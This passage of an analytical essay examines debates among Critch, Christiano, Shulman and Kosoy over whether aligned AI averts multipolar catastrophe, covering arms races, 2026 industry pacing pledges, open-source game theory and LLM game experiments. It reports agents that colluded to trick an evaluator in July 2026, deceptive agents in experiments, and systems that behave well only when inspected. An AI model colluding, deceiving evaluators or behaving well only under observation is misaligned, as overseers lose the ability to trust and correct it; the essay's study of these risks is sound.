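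*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) treats both kinds of mistake as realistic dangers. In one example, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In another, commanders defer to an AI system's faulty planning advice. The first is a small-scale case of Clifton's worry that a system can be good in one setting and bad in the next without anyone realising.

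Calibration is also hard to check for events this rare, and there is no record of wars between automated arsenals to check it against. Suppose an adviser sincerely puts the risk of such a war at 1 in 1,000 a year when it is really 1 in 50. There would still be about a 67 per cent chance ($0.98^{20}$) of twenty peaceful years, after which the adviser's estimate would look excellent.

Leaders may also delegate without thinking the systems are especially competent. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said that militaries don't necessarily want to remove humans from decisions but that competition pushes them towards it. He quoted Bob Work, a former American deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. This weakens Shulman's objection, since a government might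 consider delegation necessary even after its advisers had warned that the machines are error-prone.

The leaders in Clifton's scenario are misinformed, so a war between them would not strictly refute the claim about aligned AI and competent humans. But Shulman's third premise requires advisers who are both honest and good at predicting wars, and intent alignment guarantees only that they are honest.

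### Is it more like nuclear weapons or the climate?

Shulman compared leaders' motive to stop their own annihilation with the motive to avoid mutual nuclear destruction. He contrasted it with the motives needed to cut carbon emissions at the ideal time, which he described as cosmopolitan and altruistic. A president who starts a nuclear war may be dead within the hour, while delaying a carbon tax by ten years mostly harms people in other countries and people not yet born.

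Martin made the same comparison in "Investigating AI Takeover Scenarios", published in September 2021. He thought it unrealistic that people would deploy transformative AI after many worsening warning shots from dangerous systems. He likened this to an alternative history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where the weapons offered a temporary advantage, and annihilated each other in the 1950s.

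Martin also argued, following Anders Sandberg, that the many nuclear near misses are paradoxically reassuring because they suggest that some strong pressure keeps such incidents from escalating. As a hypothetical example, if each of twenty near misses had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be only 12 per cent. The inference isn't conclusive, because people can only count near misses in a world that survived them.

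The production web resembles each case in some ways:

| | Nuclear war | Climate change | The production web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers? | The leaders and their own people | Mostly other people and later generations | Everyone, including the leaders |
| When? | Within hours | Over decades | After years of growing prosperity |
| What does restraint cost? | Little on an ordinary day | Some cheap energy | Cheap goods, growth and perhaps military strength |
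| How obvious is the dangerous act? | Very | No single act matters much | No single act matters much |

Restraint should be easier with AI than with missiles in one respect. Firing a missile is suicidal only if the enemy can retaliate, but an unaligned AI system capable of killing everyone endangers the country that deploys it even if its rival does nothing. If leaders were certain of this, none of them would want to be the only one to deploy such a system.

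In other respects, slowing AI down should be harder. A state can keep most of the benefit of nuclear weapons without using them, because they can still deter an enemy, but an automated factory is worthless unless it runs. Slowing AI down would therefore be more like giving up nuclear weapons, where the record is much less encouraging. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence. Their leaders believe that disarming alone would destroy them politically, and adversaries are reluctant to accept even balanced mutual restraint.

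Shulman's comparison therefore fits the end of the production web better than the beginning. Once leaders can see oxygen running out, they have the same motive to act as in a nuclear crisis, but by then the factories are well defended. While the companies are still easy to stop, the choice is more like climate policy, because letting them continue brings large benefits now and a disaster later. Honest and accurate advisers would help a great deal by making the disaster vivid to leaders early. Leaders would also have a stronger reason to act than they do on climate, because they might live to see the disaster themselves.

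### What rivals did in 2026

Recent events partly test the fifth premise, that a few powerful parties can strike a bargain. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy on when dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (February 2026), in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

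This is how Critch's boards reason, since a company makes its caution depend on how close its rivals are. One defense of the change is that a company that stops alone, with others right behind it, gives up its influence and barely delays anything. But if every leading company adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless argued for slowing down together. In June he had complained about the speed of governments. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree-like creature who takes a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps:

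- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies;
- coordination within the industry on the pace of progress;
- global cooperation.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ANI reported in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development" (September 2026) that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

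"Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his own company's delay. That delay is mild evidence against the bleakest view of competition, since Meta held back a product without any agreement. But a company can abandon this kind of restraint whenever a rival gets too far ahead.

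If Amodei and Altman mean what they say, the companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma at all. Suppose a company gets 4 if both it and its rival hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back alone. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, it prefers to hold back when it expects its rival to do the same. If $p$ is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

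$$4p + (1-p) > 3p + 2(1-p),$$

which is true when $p$ is above one half. The companies then mainly need confidence in one another, and outside evaluators could supply some of it. But a company that secretly preferred to race alone would have every reason to make the same public statements. The evaluators are cheap to accept and a limit on pace is not, so agreement on the first says little about the second.

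On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee ("Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", September 2026). These commitments cover how each company checks itself and don't address how fast the companies go. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". He also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

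The two leading powers have at least agreed to talk. Axios (September 2026), in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", reported that Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. An incident channel could help prevent a flash war, because one government could quickly tell the other that its system had malfunctioned, but it would help much less with a race. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and did not agree to cap their missile forces until 1972, a very long delay by the standards of AI development.

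A slowdown also has to suit countries that are behind. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Amodei thought China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and saw no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" during the critical period. Wanting a lead is consistent with wanting a slower pace, since a lead gives whoever holds it room to be careful. But the Chinese government could see a joint slowdown on these terms as an agreement to stay behind.

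By the end of September, several rivals had said they wanted to slow down and had accepted some inspection, but neither the accord nor the dialogue set a common pace. The second of Amodei's steps may also run into antitrust law, the obstacle Critch had mentioned for his boards. After two or three weeks, it is too early to call the effort a failure, but it already shows that a shared wish to slow down doesn't by itself produce a binding agreement, even among a handful of people who can telephone one another.

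None of these leaders had the advisers that Shulman assumes. Alignment is still unsolved, so a president who received an alarming forecast from an AI system could not be sure it was honest, and no current system has a superhuman record of predicting wars or government decisions. Zuckerberg and Trump doubt that a slowdown is needed, whereas Shulman's leaders would all have heard the same warning from advisers they had good reason to believe. The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what people would do if they knew that racing would kill them. They are better evidence of how people act when they disagree about the danger and have to negotiate without much help from AI. Leaders will be in that position until someone builds advisers they can trust.

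## Could aligned AI systems arrange the cooperation themselves?

Kosoy thought that if somebody built AI systems that people could trust, people could hand much of the problem of cooperation over to those systems. In the comments on Critch's post, she first restated his argument as she understood it. Aligning a system makes it somewhat less capable, so in a competitive world, systems that nobody designed to cooperate would either be driven out by competition or gradually give up alignment, resulting in a catastrophe. Systems designed to cooperate would instead make deals that let them stay aligned. These deals would be profitable, so anyone who knew how to build cooperative systems would want to, and producing that knowledge would prevent the catastrophe. Regulation might still have to stop a few people from irrationally deploying uncooperative systems, but this would be fairly easy because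 such systems wouldn't have much of an advantage.

Kosoy saw merit in this argument but also a weakness. If each system is aligned with its own user, the users can ask their uncooperative systems to design cooperative ones. A loyal farm manager who has never negotiated a water quota can still study how quotas work. She added that uncooperative systems have a reason to become cooperative, even if each sees only a small chance that its peers will do the same. She wanted more research on these questions, but thought it plausible that solving single/single alignment would be enough to solve cooperation too.

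Shulman similarly doubted that technical work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn together by trial and error, was particularly helpful, since aligned systems could do this work themselves once they were smart enough.

### When is a small chance enough?

Take the two firms whose loyal systems race to release products. Each owner gets 3 if both restrain and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Suppose firm A's system can turn itself into one that restrains only when it is certain that the other system will restrain too. If firm B's system has made the same change with probability $p$, and otherwise races, firm A expects

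$$3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$$

after the change and 2 without it. Any chance above zero is enough if the change is free. If it costs 0.05 points, $p$ has to be above 5 per cent.

This supports Kosoy, but it assumes that no system restrains unconditionally. Suppose firm B's system does so with probability $u$. Firm A would get 4 by racing against such a system and only 3 after the change, so the change now raises firm A's expected payoff by $p-u$. Firm A benefits only if conditional cooperators are more common than unconditional ones, unless the changed system also exploits the unconditional ones.

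The calculation also requires firm A's system to be certain of what firm B's system will do, while firm B's system is trying to find out the same thing about firm A's.

### A program that reads its rival's code

Open-source game theory studies players who each submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. If both firms submit this program, both show restraint. Neither firm gains by submitting something else, because the other firm's program would then race. But the arrangement is fragile, since an extra space in just one program would make both race.

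Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a more flexible program called DUPOC, which stands for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". For the two firms, cooperating means restraining and defecting means racing. Firm A's copy of DUPOC works as follows:

1. It receives the complete code of firm B's program.
2. It goes through all strings of up to $k$ characters in alphabetical order, where $k$ is a limit that its designer chose.
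3. It checks whether each string is a valid mathematical proof that firm B's program will cooperate with it.
4. If it finds such a proof, it cooperates. If it reaches the end of the list without finding one, it defects.

DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, because a sound proof system contains no proofs of false statements. It does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, as long as the proof fits within $k$ characters. Ten characters would be too few, but Critch and colleagues expect that a billion, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough for a fact this simple.

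If both firms submit DUPOC, each program cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Both find a proof and cooperate if $k$ is large enough, even though it seems that both searches must fail. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95 per cent guessed that they would defect.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $C$ be the statement "both programs cooperate", and let $\Box C$ mean "there is a proof of $C$". If a proof of $C$ exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so $\Box C \to C$. Anyone can verify this by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove $\Box C \to C$ can also prove $C$.

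The argument for the theorem uses a sentence $\Psi$ that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of $\Psi$, then $C$." Leaving aside the length of the proofs, it has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of $\Psi$. One can then also prove that such a proof exists, by exhibiting it. Combining this fact with $\Psi$ gives a proof of $C$.
2. A proof of $C$ makes both programs cooperate, so $C$ is true.
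3. Steps 1 and 2 establish that if there is a proof of $\Psi$, then $C$. This is exactly what $\Psi$ states, so the two steps are themselves a proof of $\Psi$.
4. Since there is a proof of $\Psi$, $C$ follows.

Real programs can't search forever, so in 2019 Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if the proof system can prove, for all large $k$, that the programs cooperate whenever there is a proof of their cooperation with at most $k$ characters, then it can prove that they do cooperate for every $k$ above some threshold. The same proof works for each of these values, with little more than the digits of $k$ to fill in, so it fits within the limit once $k$ is large.

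The result also holds when the programs act with some randomness. Suppose each program cooperates with probability 0.9 if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. Then both cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time.

Programs can cooperate this way without being aligned with anyone. Two loyal systems could use DUPOC to get their owners 3 points each instead of 2, but it would work just as well for disloyal systems helping each other against their owners.

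### Programs that look cooperative and aren't

DUPOC has a counterpart, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"), which seems nicer because it cooperates by default and never exploits a cooperator. But two copies of CUPOD with a large $k$ *defect* against each other, by the same theorem, because a proof that both will defect makes both defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions which cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other could start defecting once they reveal how they work. They advise such institutions to consider adopting DUPOC-like policies first.

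They conjectured that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD if the two met, but could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a new proof system, in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must do opposite things. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. With the two firms' payoffs, CUPOD's owner gets 1 and DUPOC's owner gets 4.

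Two loyal systems can therefore each adopt a reasonable-sounding policy for cooperation and still fail to cooperate. Their designers also have to solve the small coordination problem of choosing policies that work together.

Even experts find the outcomes hard to predict. Critch and colleagues included an exercise, marked "easy", about a program meant to prevent exploitation, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. They wrote that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects, exploiting a harmless partner. Because the other program never defects, the statement "if I cooperate, the other defects" can be true only if the first program defects. A proof of this statement would make the first program defect, which would make the statement true, so Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof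 exists.

This mistake gives Kosoy's proposal some support, because AI systems may become much better than people at this sort of reasoning. People could also check some of the work without trusting whoever did it. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. But Lean can't verify that a theorem about two short programs applies to two companies.

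Searching for proofs in alphabetical order is also impractically slow. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are $10^{100}$ strings of 50 characters. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If the first string that both programs try is the right proof, they finish in a fraction of a second. A system trying to reach a deal could therefore send the proof along with its code.

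### Which deal?

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious deal, so it makes bargaining look easier than it is. The valley's twelve owners must choose among many ways of sharing the water. If one manager accepts only a quota by acreage and another accepts only equal shares, each can read the other's code and still find no proof that they will agree. Critch and colleagues left open how to build a suitable program even for a prisoner's dilemma with one added action that is more tempting and more harmful than defection.

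Christiano accepted that alignment doesn't make a system good at bargaining. An aligned system can have reason to bargain hard, since an owner who sends it to negotiate a contract may not want it to compromise when it could get a better price.

Still, Kosoy could draw a good reply from Critch's own story, in which automated companies agree on a great many trades. Critch expected them to fail when the objective is as complicated as human values, but the boards wouldn't need a contract covering everything people care about. They could start with a rule that every company holds a two-day check-in with its board each quarter, which is about as simple as a contract for steel. Critch would have to explain why systems that can agree on steel contracts can't agree on check-ins. Antitrust law might prevent it, or companies may find it harder to verify a rival's meetings than its deliveries.

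### Seeing enough of the other side

DUPOC cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify, so it defects against any program whose code is too complicated to analyse. Today's AI systems consist largely of billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can prove much about what they will do.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study programs that see only part of each other. Suppose each side can always change what its program will do without changing what the other side observes. They prove that, if players don't choose their programs at random, the stable outcomes, in which neither side gains by switching programs alone, are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides defect. A system that has become cooperative in the way Kosoy describes therefore gains nothing from the change if its peers can't detect it.

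Testing a system from the outside may not be enough. Suppose the valley's owners inspect one another's managers on ten days each year. A manager that saves water on those days and pumps freely on the others will pass. The inspections work only if the manager can't tell which days those are.

The owners' control over their own systems can cause the same difficulty. If firm B's board can secretly overrule its system at the last minute, firm A can't predict what will happen by reading the system's code. The board can make its promise believable by giving up *secret* overrides, and it can keep the power to cancel openly as long as firm A has time to respond. In a very fast contest, firm A may not have time, and the board might have to bind itself completely, as the two countries in the flash war do. The ability to change course can therefore conflict with the ability to reach agreements, although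 both help make people competent.

### What language models do with each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. They first showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a software library for studying the game, and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models may well do better, but these results are far from the certainty that DUPOC requires.

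They then had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 play against each other. At each of ten stages, an agent could inspect its opponent's previous program and the results so far. It described a strategy in words and turned it into a new program, and the two programs then played ten rounds. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with three kinds of agent:

- selfish agents, with instructions to maximise their own score;
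- cooperative agents, with instructions to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone;
- deceptive agents, with instructions to mislead their opponents where this helped.

They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, a player gains a point by picking up a coin of its own colour and loses two when the other player takes one.

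All three kinds of agent generally scored highest against cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to calculate which kinds would spread if successful agents multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, but so was an all-deceptive one. In the coin game, selfish agents took over regardless of the starting mixture.

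These agents resemble loyal systems whose owners want different things, because each kind had its own instructions and mostly followed them. But following a prompt in a game is a weak test of alignment. The instructions also stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a selfish system would choose to become cooperative. It suggests that cooperative systems can compete successfully in some settings but not in others, even when everyone's code is open.

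The cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may have had little to do with reading code. The agents' programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage, and later relied mainly on the history of play. They settled on simple variants of "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's previous move. Kimi K2's training data probably included a great deal about this strategy. Tit for tat works because the players meet again, and it would work just as well if nobody could see anyone's code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about one-off deals, which matter most if a single failure could be fatal. It also had only two players at a time, so it can't show how a whole economy of such agents would behave.

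### Who checks the design?

Clifton worried that leaders might overrate their AI systems' skill at war. They might also overrate their systems' skill at designing cooperation, since even a loyal system could recommend a disastrous scheme by mistake. If leaders can judge their systems' skill only with the help of earlier research on cooperation, as he suggested, people need some of this research before they can safely leave the rest to AI.

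Asking a second system for its opinion may help less than hoped. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and using models from different companies didn't remove it.

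Suppose each of two advisers overlooks a fatal flaw in a treaty 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it 1 per cent of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, both overlook it 10 per cent of the time. If different companies' AI systems make the same mistakes, two rival governments could receive the same false reassurance. Similar systems might cooperate more easily, as Tennenholtz's identical programs do, but they would also be less likely to notice a flaw in their agreement.

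An aligned system that detects it is bad at bargaining can at least warn its owner. Kosoy's proposal is therefore safest if people hand over the work gradually and test each scheme on problems where failure would do little harm.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

In "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which interactions among AI systems can go wrong. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to act together, as when an owner's two pumping systems both switch off because each expects the other to run. In conflict, systems fail to cooperate because their goals differ, as when the valley's managers drain the reservoir. In collusion, systems cooperate in a way that harms others, as when the managers fix the price of tomatoes.

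Loyal and capable systems should reduce miscoordination. Conflict would remain possible as long as owners want different things, though good deals could limit the damage. But collusion might become more common, because systems that are good at finding deals for their owners will also find deals that harm outsiders.

Systems can also cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that in July 2026 many of one company's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, sometimes to their own disadvantage. The agents were not doing what the company wanted, so this is evidence that AI systems can cooperate, but not that aligned systems would arrange the cooperation people need.

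### Would the help arrive in time?

Shulman thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, among humans, while AI is still in development. Kosoy's proposal can start only once people have aligned systems that are good enough at research. Until then, companies and governments have to agree not to deploy systems they can't trust. If the valley's owners rush to buy untested managers who turn out to be disloyal, the owners will have no loyal manager to ask for a quota.

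Kosoy herself pointed out that aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already deployed, and she suspected that they would need a significant head start. A program like DUPOC would protect an aligned system from exploitation by an unaligned rival, but only by defecting. Both systems would then race, so this protection would not avert the danger if the danger is the race itself.

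The timing matters less for the production web as Critch defended it. In his scenario, the boards start with AI chief executives that serve them well, and they have years of prosperity before the machines are beyond control. The boards could ask these systems for a plan as soon as they felt pressure to cancel the first check-in, and a capable system might produce one in days. They would still have to adopt the plan while their systems were loyal enough to carry it out.

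## Where did each side think the next researcher should work?

Christiano read Critch's posts as attempts to influence what junior researchers work on, and Critch agreed. The practical question was which problem one more researcher would do the most good working on, which may not be the bigger problem. If 500 plumbers are repairing a large leak and nobody is repairing a small one, the next plumber may be more useful at the small one.

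### Ten areas and their scores

Critch (2020) had answered this question four months before the production web stories, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scores ten existing research areas. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Helpfulness measures how much new work in an area would reduce existential risk, given that anyone can use the results, including for harm. Educational value measures how much a researcher who worries about existential risk would learn by working there. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of the need, however fashionable the area is. "Zero" in the second column means that the simplest case involves no human.

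| Area | Simplest case | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability: holding people responsible for what AI systems do | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability: making a system's reasoning understandable | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice: algorithms for group decisions | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
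| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations: the theory of agents and decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness when conditions change | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning: working out what people want | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

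Companies need the two areas at the bottom in order to sell products. Critch expected companies to use preference learning mostly to model customers well enough to sell to them. Accountability scores highly because he saw technology companies as black boxes. A drug company needs a licence to make synthetic viruses, and it must follow standard safety rules and let outsiders audit it. But in 2020 a company could build a dangerous AI system in a private laboratory under no comparable rules.

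Critch gives interpretability a joint top score even though it applies to a single system, partly because he thinks institutions cooperate more easily when they can see how each other's AI works. He gives multi-agent reinforcement learning, which involves many systems, only 2 because he thinks its most likely use is to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. In 2021 he told Kosoy that he had promoted this area "heavily" in the earlier post, but his scores support it mainly as a way to learn how badly groups of AI systems can behave. So Shulman's doubts about its usefulness are closer to Critch's score than their exchange suggests.

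### Giving regulators something to ask for

Critch thinks technical research can reduce existential risk mainly by preparing for what he calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures on companies, such as demands that AI be fair or not cause human extinction. Companies can dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years of research away, but this is harder to do once researchers have published a method that works.

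Koen Holtman, a commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company, objected that strict oversight often needs no new technology. Regulators already require makers of diagnostic software to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the records are poor. They could demand the same records from AI companies immediately. This is a good objection to waiting for research before regulating. But records of who tested a system can't show that the tests would have caught a system that behaves well only during testing, so regulators would still find interpretability useful.

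Shah argued that meeting governance demands also requires the kinds of research that Critch scored lowest. If a regulator requires that a chatbot never deceive people into thinking it is human, the company has to train the chatbot to follow this fuzzy rule, which is close to preference learning. The company also has to make sure the chatbot still follows the rule in unfamiliar conversations, which is robustness.

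### Does alignment research mostly bring the release date forward?

Critch considered alignment research "generally unhelpful" to existential safety except for its educational value, because progress would let companies release powerful systems sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them. He compared this worry to one he had in 2011, when he became convinced that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work that most AI researchers thought premature. He now expected alignment to take off and create a need for work on how AI systems fit into society.

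The argument assumes that companies release a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability. Christiano suggested in the comments that companies weigh reliability together with other qualities, such as speed. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a system starts with 60 points for reliability and 60 for speed, and gains 2 points of reliability and 1 of speed each month. A research breakthrough adds 6 points of reliability at the start.

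| The company releases the system when | Without the breakthrough | With the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 80 | Month 10, reliability 80 | Month 7, reliability 80 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 150 | Month 10, reliability 80 | Month 8, reliability 82 |

Under the first rule, the world loses three months and gets nothing in return, while under the second it loses two months and gets a somewhat more reliable system. Christiano's model therefore still includes the lost time that worried Critch, but adds a benefit to weigh against it. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct.

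Christiano later pointed out that this fits badly with the production web, in which boards give up some alignment for speed. Critch answered that he had meant a threshold, and that by default companies would set it in the wrong place. They would deploy a system once it was reliable enough to preserve or increase its owner's competitive advantage, which requires less reliability than a world economy in which humanity survives. An owner in the valley buys an AI manager once she trusts it to get water for her farm, whether or not the reservoir can support twelve managers like it.

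This answer explains why a system can satisfy its buyer and still endanger everyone else, but it doesn't show that reliability is the only factor. If boards trade reliability for speed, research that makes reliability easier to achieve should lead them to give up less of it. Critch conceded that easier alignment would make the trade less tempting. It remained unclear how much alignment research changes release dates, and he noted that confidentiality agreements cover much of the relevant information about companies' plans.

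### From one user to a whole society

If somebody solved single/single alignment, Christiano saw two default ways for society to go on from there:

- Firms and governments would form as they do today and use the same alignment techniques as individuals, so that their AI systems served the organisation.
- AI systems that each represent one person would take part in existing institutions, such as markets and democracies.

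Christiano asked which dangers on these routes technical research could reduce. Critch had warned that individually aligned AI would make society too complicated for people to follow or hold to account. Christiano replied that helping people understand and influence society is a job for systems that serve their users well. Apart from alignment, he favoured improving institutions directly and making AI relatively better at the tasks that help guide society. He didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do either.

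Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier. He wanted AI systems that "fit into" society, meaning that outsiders can see what a system is doing and can tell that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise people would fight over those questions. A well-aligned system might redesign itself this way for its user's sake, but he preferred to build systems that way from the start, and thought this was necessary to get existential risk below 3 or even 1 per cent.

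In the valley, such a manager would keep a pumping log that the neighbours can read. An owner gains little by being the only one to buy this feature, so managers designed only to please their owners might not have it. But the owners could insist on logs, just as investors and the law insist that companies publish audited accounts. Someone would have to invent a log that managers can't falsify, which is technical work, and get the owners to require it, which is the institutional work Christiano had in mind.

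One kind of work may also depend on the other. The commenter Nisan gave the example of a system that helps two people draw up a contract within a policy that a third person wrote. Its designers would first have to know how to build a system that does what a single person wants. Kosoy said that a researcher choosing between the two kinds of work would need to know how fast each would progress anyway, how hard it is, and how much it depends on the other. She found Critch's case for putting social questions first unconvincing without more detail on these points.

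### Companies that try and fail

In the 2021 discussion, Critch mainly argued that companies would pay for alignment anyway. He said he would direct more researchers to alignment if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. Few people concerned with existential risk were studying multi/multi delegation, although competition would strongly affect what owners wanted from their systems. For this work he had newcomers in mind, especially people who would otherwise make AI more capable. He wasn't asking Christiano to change fields, and he didn't want to convert other alignment researchers unless the subject naturally interested them.

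Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story are trying to make their systems do what they want but failing, so an incentive to solve the problem doesn't guarantee a solution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on alignment and 50 on multi/multi delegation, and that within each field, every doubling in size removes a fixed amount of risk. One more person would then move the smaller field about twenty times as far toward its next doubling as they would move alignment. Alignment is therefore the better choice only if doubling the alignment field removes more than about twenty times as much risk as doubling the other. Shulman's view that alignment would eliminate most of the risk doesn't imply a difference that large.

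The headcount can be misleading, though. Perhaps 950 of the 1,000 are making chatbots follow instructions, and only 50 are studying systems that appear obedient and hide what they do. Customers pay companies to fix the failures they notice, which leaves out the unnoticed failures in Christiano's story. If those are the dangerous ones, research on them could be as neglected as the areas Critch favoured. The agents that worked together to trick their company's evaluator in July 2026 also show that a company can fail to get obedient systems even when it wants them.

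### Are coordination problems among AI systems special?

Christiano expected reasonably aligned AI systems to have much the same coordination problems as people. He therefore thought it generally more valuable to study and improve how existing people and institutions coordinate than to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch thought the coordination problems of AI systems were distinctive. He also thought Christiano might be underestimating how much technical work could help humans cooperate, and gave the example of smart contracts, which let people commit to a deal that everyone can inspect.

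Each side has a point. Two programs can cooperate by proving theorems about each other's code, which people cannot do. But a smart contract can't verify that a board held the meeting it promised. Someone has to check, and the other parties have to trust whoever checks, as in an agreement between people.

Christiano had also thought Critch was suggesting that cooperation itself was the problem. Critch said the problem was a failure to cooperate *on alignment*, and that solving it required being good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano thought this meant they broadly agreed. He saw better coordination as one of several ways to make alignment more likely, along with greater wisdom or intelligence. He thought such general improvements were a less efficient way to improve alignment in particular, but would help with many other problems too. Critch agreed that for any given release date,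 better alignment and better cooperation would complement each other.

They still disagreed about which kind of work a newcomer should choose. Shah's best guess was that technical researchers would have more impact by working on intent alignment, all else being equal, but he thought a person's own interest in the topics mattered more. That advice is sensible if an additional researcher would do about as much good in either field. If she really would do twenty times as much good in one of them, greater enthusiasm for the other would rarely make up the difference.

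### Did the area stay neglected?

In April 2021 Critch predicted that researchers concerned with existential risk would continue to neglect multi/multi delegation for at least three to five years. The subject was already attracting attention. In December 2020, Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues had published "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", which asks how AI research could help people and machines cooperate. It divides the abilities this requires into understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions.

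The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million. Critch had singled out Vincent Conitzer's research group in 2020 for its work on agent foundations, and Conitzer went on to direct a laboratory for cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025, the foundation published Hammond and colleagues' "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", and Krueger and others drew attention to gradual disempowerment. By 2026, there was enough work on social choice and AI alignment to fill surveys.

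The field is still small next to alignment. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety projects through a single call for proposals. That is more than two and a half times the foundation's whole initial commitment, and AI companies also spend their own money on alignment. Critch didn't say how he would measure neglect. His forecast seems right if "neglected" means receiving much less money than alignment, but wrong if it means that hardly anyone works on the subject.

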